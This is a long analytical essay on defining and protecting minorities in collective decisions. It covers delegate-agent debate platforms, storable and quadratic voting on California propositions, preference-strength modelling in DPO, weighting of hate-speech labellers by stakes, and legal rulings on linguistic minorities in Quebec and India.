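*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents stand in for people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join debates while the user is away, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals. The platform picks the winner using the Schulze rule, as the Habermas Machine does. Low and colleagues specify that the agents have no perspectives of their own, so a minority position on Habermolt belongs to the users.

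A position can also disappear because an agent fails to express it. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views, so the agents may not explain the whole difference.

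Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or may never have read it. To measure whether users' positions survive, researchers would have to ask users for them directly, then check whether each one reached the agent's opinion and the winning statement.

Low and colleagues had two language models read each agent's notes and opinion and judge which of two statements better represented that agent's user. The platform's winning statements beat a simple AI-written summary in 62% of one judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the other's. Another method, which asked a model for candidate statements based on distinctive minority positions, won 14% and 23%. Because the score pools all users, a statement that suits a small group very well can still lose badly. Reporting the win rate separately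 for users with less common views would show whether the method helped them.

Habermolt's agents could also pass on information about stakes. A user might tell her agent that a proposed road would force her to move, and the agent could include this in its opinion and rank the statements accordingly. The Schulze rule would still give her ranking the same weight as the ranking of a user in another city.

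## Storable and quadratic votes on four California propositions: a minority defined by intensity

Storable votes and quadratic voting let people put more weight on the issues they care about most, unlike majority voting or the Schulze rule. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both systems on four initiatives from the run-up to California's 2016 ballot. In simulated elections, the smaller side sometimes won under each system, but the winning minority did not always care more than the majority it beat.

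### Dahl's problem of intensity

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether a minority that cares greatly should prevail over a majority that hardly cares. Casella and Sanchez read him as answering yes, for ethical as well as practical reasons, as long as the minority really is intense and the majority indifferent. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) found no ethical argument in Dahl's book for departing from majority rule, only a concern for political stability.

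Dahl doubted that anyone could write a rule for such cases, partly because intensity is hard to observe. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, graduate students' notes on the book, he considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate and concluded that neither solves the problem. Other theorists wanted no exception. Kendall and Carey quote Henry Mayo, who held in 1960 that a bare majority of lukewarm people should overrule a passionate minority of just under half, although he thought the case artificial.

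Kendall and Carey imagine two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, while Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey reject the idea that his preference should win merely because it is intense. They also doubt that poll questions about whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way a political system could use. One reason to share this doubt is that respondents give up nothing by answering "strongly". If the group always did what the person with the strongest feelings wanted, Mr Smith could get his way every evening by claiming to feel strongly.

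Under storable votes and quadratic voting, a voter who expresses a stronger preference on one issue has less influence left for the others.

### A bonus vote, or votes at a rising price

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example with 100 citizens and three proposals. The 55 members of group A favor all three proposals, and the 45 members of group B oppose them. The table shows how much each member values winning and how many votes each side gets, first if everyone has one regular vote per proposal, and then if everyone also casts a single bonus vote on the proposal they value most.

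| Issue | Value to each A member | Value to each B member | Regular votes, A–B | With bonus votes, A–B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 55–45 | 110–45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 55–45 | 55–45 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55–45 | 55–90 |

Under majority voting, group A wins all three issues. Group B can't change this by trading votes, since A has nothing to gain from a trade. With bonus votes, B wins issue 3, which is worth 135 to its members and only 55 to A's. The total value to citizens of the three decisions rises from 330 to 410.

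The majority can still defend an issue if it cares enough. Group A could hold issue 3 by moving 36 of its bonus votes there, giving it 91 votes to B's 90. That would leave it 19 bonus votes, too few to protect a second issue if B's members switched to that one. Casella and Gelman (2008) analyzed the version for large electorates, in which each voter has one regular vote per issue and one bonus vote.

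Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of "voices" to spend on votes, and the number of voices needed is the square of the number of votes cast on an issue. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, an earlier version of the California study, Casella and Sanchez (2019) explain that one vote on an issue takes one voice and ten votes take 100.

The square makes it worthwhile to spread votes in proportion to intensity. Suppose a voter has 25 voices and values winning two issues at 3 and 4. If every vote cost the same, she would do best to spend everything on the second issue. With the quadratic price, each further vote on an issue costs more than the last, so she stops when the extra cost is in line with the value. If *vₖ* is the value of issue *k* and *Y* is the budget, her best number of votes is

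*xₖ* = √*Y* × *vₖ* / √(Σ*v*²).

Here the formula gives 5 × 3/5 = 3 votes on the first issue and 4 on the second, which use 9 + 16 = 25 voices. It assumes that she expects every extra vote to have the same chance of changing the result. Casella and Sanchez acknowledge that this generally isn't true, but suggest that the differences may be too subtle for voters to take into account.

### Four propositions and 100 points

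In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They asked about four propositions:

- **Bilingual education:** allow bilingual classes in public schools again.
- **Immigration:** require state police to check immigration status after an infraction and report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities.
- **Teachers' tenure:** raise the experience teachers need for tenure from two years to five.
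- **Public vote on bonds:** require voters' approval for public infrastructure projects of more than $2 billion.

Each person first said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. The researchers assigned people at random to one of two simplified ballots. After removing people who failed an attention check or gave contradictory answers, they had 306 people in the storable-votes sample and 313 in the quadratic sample. To encourage serious voting, they promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of any proposition that passed under the new ballot.

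People in the storable-votes sample added one bonus vote to their four regular votes. People in the quadratic sample used four colours of vote instead of doing the arithmetic. The last column shows the weight each vote would have if a person split four voices evenly under the exact quadratic price.

| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each | Total weight | Exact quadratic weight of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
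| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.15 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A person chose one colour and cast each vote on a different proposition. This ballot is easy to explain, but it forces people to give equal weight to every proposition they vote on. People also concentrated their votes more than they should have under the theory. Given their points, 24% should have chosen the single red vote, but 40% did. In the other sample, 74% cast the bonus vote on the proposition they had given the most points.

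### Scoring an outcome by points

To judge the outcomes, Casella and Sanchez treat points as a measure of how much a person values winning. If person *i* gives proposition *k* a total of *bᵢₖ* points, the welfare produced by voting system *S* is

*W*(*S*) = Σ *bᵢₖ*, counting only the propositions that *i*'s side wins under *S*.

The highest possible welfare, *W*\*, occurs when the side with more points wins every proposition. *R* is the welfare expected from tossing a coin on each proposition, which is half of all the points. The researchers' main measure is the share of the surplus over coin-tossing that a system captures:

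share of surplus = (*W*(*S*) − *R*) / (*W*\* − *R*)

For example, suppose 100 people vote on two propositions. On the first, 60 people with 1,800 points between them outvote 40 people with 2,200. On the second, the larger side has 4,000 points and the smaller side 2,000. Majority voting produces welfare of 1,800 + 4,000 = 5,800. The maximum is 6,200, and tossing a coin would give 5,000 on average, so majority voting captures 800/1,200, or 67%, of the surplus.

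In the actual samples, neither storable votes nor quadratic voting changed any outcome. Majorities favoured bilingual education and the public vote on bonds, and opposed the other two propositions. In the quadratic sample, every winning side also had more points. In the storable-votes sample, the immigration proposition failed by 129 votes to 125, although its supporters had assigned more points in total than its opponents.

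The bonus vote should have helped in that case, but the margin against the proposition grew to 181–170 because opponents cast 52 bonus votes on it and supporters only 45. Some supporters had given immigration their highest points but spent the bonus vote elsewhere, and some opponents had spent it on immigration but given their highest points to another proposition. There were 43 such mismatches on both sides, and if these people had all followed their points, the proposition would have passed by 180 to 174. Casella and Sanchez caution that the asymmetry involves few people and may be noise.

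### Ten thousand resampled elections

Since each person had one budget for all four propositions, each sample is a single observation. To learn how often the new systems would change an outcome, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections from each sample. For each election, they drew as many people as the sample contained, with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. Each person drawn kept their opinions, points and votes.

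The researchers ran these simulations with people's actual votes and with three artificial ways of voting: one based on a statistical model of the observed choices, one that followed the theory, and one that followed the theory half the time and voted randomly otherwise. They also pooled the two samples to compare the systems on the same population. Nobody had used both ballots, so the pooled simulations include only the artificial votes. The table gives averages over the ways of voting.

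| | Storable, own sample | Quadratic, own sample | Storable, combined | Quadratic, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations with a minority victory | 35% | 30% | 18% | 34% |
| Share of surplus | 85% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Share of surplus under majority voting | 71% | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| Minority-victory simulations that lost welfare | 11% | 31% | 14% | 13% |

Storable votes produced more minority victories in the separate samples, but quadratic voting produced nearly twice as many in the combined sample. The separate samples differed by chance in how much a system could improve on majority voting. In the quadratic voting sample, majority voting captured 94% of the surplus and quadratic voting captured 98%, so the higher figure is not evidence that quadratic voting is better than storable votes, which captured 85% in their own sample. In the combined sample, the differences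 in average surplus among storable votes, quadratic voting and majority voting were not statistically significant.

### Which minority victories count

A benchmark that defines a minority by headcount credits a voting system every time the smaller side wins. If the benchmark defines it by intensity, a win counts only when it raises welfare, that is, when the smaller side cared more in total.

With people's actual votes, each system produced at least one minority victory in 35% of simulations, so the two tie on the headcount measure. But 28% of those simulations under storable votes, and 36% under quadratic voting, had lower welfare than under majority voting. Removing them leaves about 25% of all simulations for storable votes and 22% for quadratic voting. Averaged over all four ways of voting, storable votes lead by 35% to 30% on headcount and by about 31% to 20% once the lower-welfare cases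 are removed. In the combined sample, quadratic voting leads by 34% to 18% on headcount and by about 29% to 16% after the same removal.

These figures classify whole simulations, so a simulation with one good minority victory and another slightly worse one would count as a loss. A benchmark could avoid this by scoring each proposition separately.

Casella and Sanchez also simulated a quadratic ballot that gave everyone a regular vote on each proposition in addition to the coloured votes, and the two measures diverged. In the quadratic sample, the change reduced the average rate of minority victories from 30% to 19%, which would count as a serious failure on a headcount benchmark. But the share of those simulations that lost welfare also fell, from 31% to 18%, and the system captured about as much of the surplus as before. Most of the lost minority victories had made little difference to welfare.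 Majority voting, which always scores zero on headcount, captured 94% of the surplus in the same sample.

An intensity benchmark also has to count the cases in which a minority should have won but lost. In the storable-votes simulations, the smaller side on immigration had more points 52% of the time. In the quadratic simulations, the smaller side had more points only 18% of the time on immigration, 12% on bilingual education and almost never on the other two propositions. By this standard, a minority therefore should have won in at most 30% of the quadratic simulations, fewer than the 35% in which a minority did win with people's actual votes.

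### Student elections at Columbia

The resampling method came from an earlier study. *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2010) surveyed students who voted in the 2006 elections at two schools of Columbia University. The students rated the importance of each two-candidate contest from 1 to 10 and said where they would have cast a bonus vote. The bonus votes would not have changed any result among the 276 usable responses from the School of General Studies or the 502 from Columbia College.

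One College contest was close to the situation Dahl described. The leading candidate for academic affairs representative had 230 supporters in the sample, who gave the contest an average importance of 4.9. The other candidate had 195 supporters, who gave it an average of 6.1. The smaller side therefore had a higher total importance, about 1,190 against 1,127. It also got more bonus votes, 38 to 30, but still lost by 260 votes to 233.

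In the resampled College elections, the minority won at least one contest 11% to 29% of the time, depending on how the researchers assumed students would use the bonus vote. Welfare rose in 86% to 96% of those cases. At General Studies, where the two sides in the close contests cared about equally, the minority won about 15% of the time, and welfare rose in at most 72% of those cases. When the simulations used the students' own stated choices, the average effect there was slightly negative.

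With those stated choices, a headcount benchmark would rank General Studies above the College, by 16% to 11%, even though the College's minority victories were much more likely to raise welfare. Survey respondents were also more engaged than other voters, and some contests were closer among them than in the full electorate. The rates therefore describe people like the respondents rather than Columbia's elections as a whole.

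### What points and scores can measure

A fixed budget of 100 points shows only how much a person cares about one proposition relative to the others. Suppose two people each give immigration 70 points. One cares about it intensely, while the other barely cares about any of the four propositions but cares about this one the most. Their answers add the same amount to the welfare total because everyone has 100 points to distribute.

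The points also depend on what else is on the ballot. A voter might give bilingual education 50 of her 100 points. If the ballot also included a death penalty measure and she gave it 80 points, she would have only 20 left for the original four propositions. Bilingual education would drop to 10 points if she kept the same proportions, although she feels no differently about it. If a benchmark classified positions as intense only above, say, 40 points, hers would lose its protection.

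The California results also cannot show how much this matters, because people express intensity through a fixed budget of votes and the researchers measure welfare through a fixed budget of points. If supporters of a proposition cared twice as much about politics in general as its opponents did, neither the votes nor the welfare measure would reflect it.

A free scale like the one at Columbia can record such differences, but it also lets students exaggerate. A student who rates every contest 10 has five times the influence of one who rates every contest 2. Casella and colleagues therefore also divided each student's scores by that student's total, which gives these two students the same weight. In all seven contests, the same side had the higher total with both the original and the adjusted scores. This is reassuring about those contests, but students had little reason to inflate their scores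 because the scores had no effect on who won. They would have a reason to do so if the scores decided the election.

Economists have also proposed asking people what they would pay for a decision, with taxes set so that answering honestly is the best strategy. Casella and Sanchez object that such payments tie a person's influence to their wealth. Another approach is to make voting take a little effort, so that people with weak preferences stay at home, but the result will be biased if voting is harder for people on one side. Even a perfect measure of how much people care would not show how much the decision affects them.

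### Inferring preference strength in language-model training

The pairwise choices used to train language models usually come without intensity ratings. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to infer from those choices how preference strength varies. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

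DPO predicts choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, but multiplies the difference in reward, Δ*r*, by a number *β* that controls how sharply raters respond to it. The probability is then σ(*β*Δ*r*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). Standard DPO uses the same *β* for every comparison. MixDPO instead uses a distribution of *β* values, whose shape it learns during training, and averages the probability over that distribution.

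If the reward difference is 10 and *β* is fixed at 0.1, the predicted probability is σ(1), or 73%. If half the comparisons instead had a *β* of 0.02 and the other half 0.18, the probabilities would be 55% and 86%, which average about 70%.

Imai and colleagues tested two versions, one using lognormal distributions and the other gamma distributions, on two small models and three sets of human preferences. A GPT-4 model compared the trained models' answers with those of a starting model that had not learned from the preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

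| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

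The paper highlights the gamma version's gain of 11.2 points in the first row. A fuller table in the appendix gives a smaller gain for the same setting, from 58.7% to 64.0%. The gamma version did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset from only about 115 raters. PRISM and Community Alignment come from far larger and more varied groups, and the learned spread of *β* was generally wider on those two datasets.

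On PRISM, MixDPO also fitted the choices of raters in different age, gender, education and employment groups better than DPO did. Because the test grouped raters by demographics, it does not show whether the model preserved positions that a few raters held strongly.

The method would have difficulty identifying such positions. It averages over the same distribution for every comparison, so two choices with the same reward difference affect training equally, even if one rater cared deeply and the other clicked almost at random. All raters also share a single reward, and *β* is always positive. As Imai and colleagues acknowledge, the model describes how strongly people respond to a common idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. The choices of a small group with the opposite taste would look like noise, however intense its preferences were.

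## Hate-speech labels: a minority defined by what is at stake for it

Developers of hate-speech filters also tend to treat outvoted opinions as noise. They pay several people to label each comment as offensive or not, take the majority vote as the correct label, and train a program to reproduce it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority rule. But few of a comment's labellers may belong to the group it attacks, whose members usually have the most to lose if the comment stays up.

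A designer who defines minorities by stakes would protect the opinion of the people a comment attacks, whatever the size of their group. This requires knowing who the labellers are, but more than half of the datasets in the survey report no demographic information about them.

### Ten labellers and one comment

Suppose ten people label a comment about a religious group. Two of them belong to the group, and both call the comment harmful. Of the other eight, one agrees with them and seven do not.

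- By majority vote, the comment is not harmful, 7–3.
- By the targeted group's vote, it is harmful, 2–0.
- In a weighted vote, each targeted labeller counts *w* and everyone else counts 1. "Harmful" gets 2*w* + 1 and "not harmful" gets 7, so the label changes when *w* is above 3. At exactly 3, the vote is tied at 7–7.

At the turning point, the two targeted labellers are 20% of the labellers but have 43% of the weight (6 of 14 votes). If they had disagreed with each other, the totals would have been *w* + 1 and *w* + 7, so no weight could have changed the label.

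A filter that lets this comment through is right by the first label and wrong by the second, so the choice of label also affects how accurate a filter appears. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, and reports that 42.6% of all disagreement among its labellers was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Two classifiers were right about roughly 80% of the posts that labellers agreed on and 58% of the disputed ones. An apparent error on a disputed post may be a real mistake, or it may match the label chosen by someone who was outvoted.

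### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system to find comments on which the targeted group disagrees with the majority. It combined two small language models:

1. GPT-2 reads the comment and names the group or groups it targets.
2. The system looks for those groups in short descriptions of the annotators, the people who rated the comments. A description might state that the reader is a 55–64-year-old white woman who thinks religion is very important.
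3. RoBERTa reads the comment and the description of each annotator in the targeted group, and predicts that person's rating from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive).
4. If the predicted ratings differ from the majority's, the system can flag the comment as possibly mislabelled or send it to a human moderator.

The ratings came from a dataset by Kumar and colleagues (2021), in which five annotators rated each of about 107,000 comments. The annotators also answered questions about their online experiences, such as whether they had been personally targeted by toxic content. The table compares the average prediction errors of a baseline given only the comment and a model also given the annotators' demographics and survey answers.

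| Quantity predicted | All annotators, comment only | All annotators, with descriptions | Targeted group, comment only | Targeted group, with descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance of ratings | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The descriptions help in every row, but the better model still predicts the targeted group's average less accurately than the baseline predicts everyone's, with an error of 0.59 against 0.49. One likely reason is that this "average" often comes from a single person. Five randomly chosen raters, like the Habermas Machine's groups of five, will often include nobody from a small group. If the group makes up a tenth of the annotators, five raters will include two or more of its members only 8% of the time. An error of 0.59 is also large enough to move many comments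 across the line between "not offensive" and "slightly offensive".

Identifying the targeted group was even harder. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-2 named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were targeted for their race. Its list of targets also included racists and millennials. Few designers would want to give racists the final word on whether a comment attacking them is hateful, so being the target of a comment is only a rough sign of having a stake that deserves protection.

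### Letting the developer fill the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used the same ratings but let the developer choose the group. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system fills it with suitable annotators 100 times. It reports the verdict of the median jury and how many juries reached each result.

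The developer can also vary the jury's makeup with the comment. In one scenario, the owner of a news forum reserves four of the twelve seats for the group that an article concerns. Suppose everyone in the targeted group and one in eight other people would call the comment from the earlier example harmful, and that this verdict requires seven votes. With four reserved seats, only about 7% of juries would call the comment harmful. With six, about 55% would, which is just enough to change the median verdict.

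In Gordon and colleagues' tests, the standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, was off by an average of 0.87 points for white annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. Jury learning cut these errors to 0.60 and 0.65.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to each design a jury, and analysed 16 of the results. The annotators behind the standard classifier were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, and they reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. Most of these moderators wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten of the 16 also gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, so the juries were only partly based on stakes. The reversals mostly affected divisive comments. Two annotators of a reversed comment disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for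 other comments. Whether the reversals were improvements depends on whose judgment should count, which is what the moderators were asked to decide.

### Asking newer models to speak for a group

A developer today might ask a large language model to estimate how a group would judge a comment. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested this on 120 comments by asking models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each one toxic. They compared the answers with the judgments of at least 50 members of each group. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. By that measure, such an estimate would be a better guide to a group's average opinion than the two targeted labellers in the example.

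However, the estimates became less accurate for rarer and more narrowly defined groups. People were also better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ about a particular comment, and a system that looks for outvoted groups relies on such predictions. Amin and colleagues add that in some high-stakes settings the affected people should make the decision themselves, even if a model would estimate their opinion more accurately.

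*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports worse results from 23 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. It compares each model's predicted spread of ratings with the actual spread in each group. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models best matched white, college-educated annotators. Telling a model to judge as a member of a minority group tended to move its predictions further from that group's real ratings, most of all for offensiveness. Each text has only about six real ratings across all groups, but the paper checks its group comparisons with measures less sensitive to small numbers of ratings.

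*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) had earlier reported a more reassuring result, that a model's agreement with annotators depended mainly on how disputed a text was and much less on the annotators' demographics. But these two factors can overlap, as in the example, where the comment is disputed largely because the targeted labellers disagreed with most of the others.

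*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that predicted annotators' ratings at least as well as Jury Learning, the original jury system, and trained about twice as fast.

### Stakes without strong feelings

People can be badly affected by a comment and still not object to it. A man may not recognise a coded phrase that encourages others to harass his community. A woman who reads insults about her religion every day may rate another 1 out of 4 because she has given up expecting anything better. Someone outside both groups may be furious about the same comments and rate them 4. Giving labellers a fixed number of votes to distribute among the comments they care about would give the outsider more influence and the other two less.

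Weighting by stakes doesn't solve this problem, because a weight changes only how much an answer counts. If the two targeted labellers in the example had called the comment harmless out of resignation, giving them a weight of 4 each would have turned a 9–1 vote for "harmless" into 15–1. The extra weight would work against the people it was meant to protect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call such cases particularly difficult, citing women who support decisions that keep them in a dominated position. They leave open what the proper democratic attitude is.

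Benchmark designers could at least distinguish targeted labellers who do not know the coded phrase from those who are resigned to such comments. They could explain the phrase to the labellers and ask them to rate the comment again, and they could ask how the comment would affect them as well as how offensive they find it.

### Why the people affected should have more power

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power over a decision should be proportional to stakes would support giving the targeted labellers more weight. One of their arguments is that equal respect, which people often cite in favour of equal votes, supports them only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes give people whom the decision barely affects control over those with the most to lose.

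Another argument is about autonomy. A person should decide alone on matters that affect only her, such as what to believe. By extension, the more a shared decision affects her, the more say she should have in it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that countries already roughly apply this idea when they leave local matters to local voters.

Their third argument is the theorem linking weighted votes to total benefit. The theorem requires a separate set of weights for every pair of options. A labeller might have a great deal at stake in whether a forum removes a threat or leaves it up, but very little in whether the forum removes or hides it. Juries that change with the comment partly meet this requirement, but a fixed jury does not.

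Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for listening to the targeted group: its members are the most affected, and they probably know the most about the harm. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept only the first as a reason for extra votes. They think people with relevant knowledge should influence a decision by persuading others. But labellers usually work alone, so the two targeted labellers cannot explain a coded phrase to the other eight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that better-informed people might have more votes when people share the same interests and differ only in knowledge. This exception could apply if the label is meant to answer a factual question, such as whether the comment will lead to harassment, but it fits less well if the label determines whether the comment stays up.

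The principle also gives power to people whom *When the Majority is Wrong* leaves out. Someone who writes a comment has a stake in whether a filter removes it, especially if the filter has misclassified a political post as abuse. Children may be the targets of a comment but are unlikely to be paid labellers. For people who cannot represent their own interests, Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest giving their share of power to suitable trustees. Under the same principle, a labeller with no stake would get no vote.

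### Whoever measures the stakes gains power

In the example, the comment stays up if *w* is 2 and comes down if *w* is 4, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately exclude a relevant group, or fill a jury with racists, which would produce a racist filter. They also worry that platforms could blame a jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility.

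Fleisig and colleagues try not to leave the choice of jurors to developers, who may not recognise whom a comment targets or may pick jurors who share their views. They detect the targeted groups automatically, but this gives the choice to whoever trained the detector, and the paper's detector often got the groups wrong.

People who agree that votes should be weighted by stakes can still disagree about the weights. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, want a person's weight to depend on how much a decision affects her, and object to adjusting it for social justice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would allow stakes to count for more when a person is badly off. If a comment affected each targeted labeller 2.5 times as much as anyone else, it would stay up with a weight of 2.5 but be removed if the weight were raised to 3.5 because the group is poor.

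The main reply to this objection is that a majority vote also involves a choice of weights. It gives everyone a weight of 1, and whoever recruits the labellers decides how many belong to each group. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it. Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. A benchmark could similarly report the weight for targeted labellers at which each comment's label changes. If a label changes at a weight of 3, readers could judge whether those labellers have that much more at stake, without having to trust the designer's estimate.

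This reply is convincing about openness, but stakes are still not easy to measure, because labellers would have to disclose their religion, sexual orientation or other private facts. The people with the most at stake could be the hardest to find, since, as Fleisig and colleagues note, members of a group facing serious persecution may not be able to identify themselves safely.

### When members of the targeted group disagree

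Members of a group can share a stake in an issue and still disagree about it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes this point about reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of a group have adopted for their own use. It argues that comparing a group's members with outsiders misses disagreements among the members.

An average can hide such differences. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four women and four men rated a comment about laws on women's bodies. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 4, the men gave ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the women gave 0, 0, 2 and 4, so both groups averaged 1.5. When the researchers told a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its prediction on "not offensive at all" (0), which only half of the women had chosen.

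Fleisig and colleagues warn against assuming that a group's members all agree, so they predict how much the members will disagree. A comment that divides the targeted group could then go to a human moderator. Jury Learning models individuals for the same reason. Using only group membership, it predicted a person's rating with an average error of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. Adding what it had learned about each individual reduced the error to 0.61, so more than two thirds of the total improvement over the standard classifier came from differences that the recorded groups did not explain.

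Combining several characteristics also helps. In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, knowing only an annotator's race left the error for individual ratings at 0.88, but the full set of demographic facts reduced it to 0.79. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) similarly found that combinations of characteristics explained differences in ratings, although earlier work with single characteristics had found no benefit.

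Another option is to group annotators by how they rate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) did this, and its models predicted labels better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator separately. Annotators within these clusters agree more, but the clusters no longer identify who is affected. In the ten-labeller example, the outsider who called the comment harmful could be in the same cluster as the two people it attacks.

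## Quebec, India and Switzerland: a minority in one population and a majority in another

In the hate-speech example, two of the ten labellers belonged to the religious group that a comment attacked. In a country where most people follow that religion, the same two would belong to the majority. Courts and constitution drafters have had to choose explicitly which population to count. The Canadian and Indian cases concern groups that share a language or a religion, while the Swiss case concerns positions in a national vote.

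### English speakers in Quebec

In December 1988, Quebec passed Bill 178, which allowed only French on outdoor commercial signs. The Supreme Court of Canada had struck down a similar rule a week earlier, so the province invoked a constitutional clause that lets a legislature override certain rights. An official had already told Gordon McIntyre, an undertaker, that his sign, "Kelly Funeral Home", broke the province's language law. McIntyre and two other English-speaking business owners, John Ballantyne and Elizabeth Davidson, complained to the United Nations. They relied partly on Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right of linguistic minorities to use their own language.

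The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989* (1993) rejected the Article 27 claim because English speakers are a majority in Canada as a whole and so could not be a linguistic minority in any part of it. The article refers to minorities in "States", which the Committee took to mean the countries that ratified the Covenant. Another article extends the Covenant to every part of a federal country, and the Committee treated this as confirmation that provinces do not count separately. It said that a group that is a local majority, as French speakers are in Quebec, can still claim protection as a minority of the whole country.

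Although the three business owners could not use the right reserved for minorities, they won under the article on freedom of expression. The Committee accepted that French speakers were in a vulnerable position in Canada, but found that Quebec could protect them without banning English, for instance by requiring signs in both languages.

McIntyre's town had about 15,600 inhabitants, of whom 5,600 (36%) spoke English. English speakers were outnumbered in the town and the province but not in the country. Quebec's government argued for looking beyond Canada as well, because English also dominates North America.

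Eight Committee members signed five separate opinions, two of which questioned the national count. Elizabeth Evatt, joined by three colleagues, agreed that the business owners might have no Article 27 claim, but objected to defining a minority solely by its numbers nationwide. She warned that a country might then owe nothing under Article 27 to a minority in an autonomous province. She also thought that the article on federal countries could support a different reading, and that the Committee could have decided the case without settling the question. Bertil Wennergren wanted the Committee to decide what counts as a minority case by case.

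The other three opinions made different arguments. Birame Ndiaye accepted French speakers as the minority but reached the opposite conclusion about the signs, because he thought protecting their language justified the ban. Kurt Herndl considered the minority question moot in a case about free expression, and Waleed Sadi thought the business owners should have gone back to the Canadian courts first. Ndiaye's disagreement with the rest of the Committee shows that people can agree on who the minority is and still disagree about what protecting it requires.

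Canadian law identifies linguistic minorities within individual provinces. *Language Rights* quotes the Supreme Court of Canada on the "English-speaking minority in Quebec" and the French-speaking minorities elsewhere. In a parliamentary exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, a speaker described Quebec itself as the real minority. The speaker contrasted the Committee's view with Canada's Official Languages Act, which treats Quebec's English speakers as a minority, and asked whether the Act created a democratic deficit.

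### The Indian state as the unit

India's constitution gives religious and linguistic minorities the right to set up and run their own schools and colleges, but does not define a minority. In *T.M.A. Pai Foundation v. State of Karnataka* (2002), a case about how far governments may regulate private colleges, the Supreme Court had to decide whether to compare a group's size with the population of its state or of the whole country.

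India drew its state borders largely around languages, and created Andhra Pradesh for speakers of Telugu. If minority status depended on a group's share of the national population, Telugu speakers would be a linguistic minority in the state created for them, which the majority of the judges thought would defeat the purpose of linguistic states. The constitution mentions religious and linguistic minorities together, so these judges also defined religious minorities state by state.

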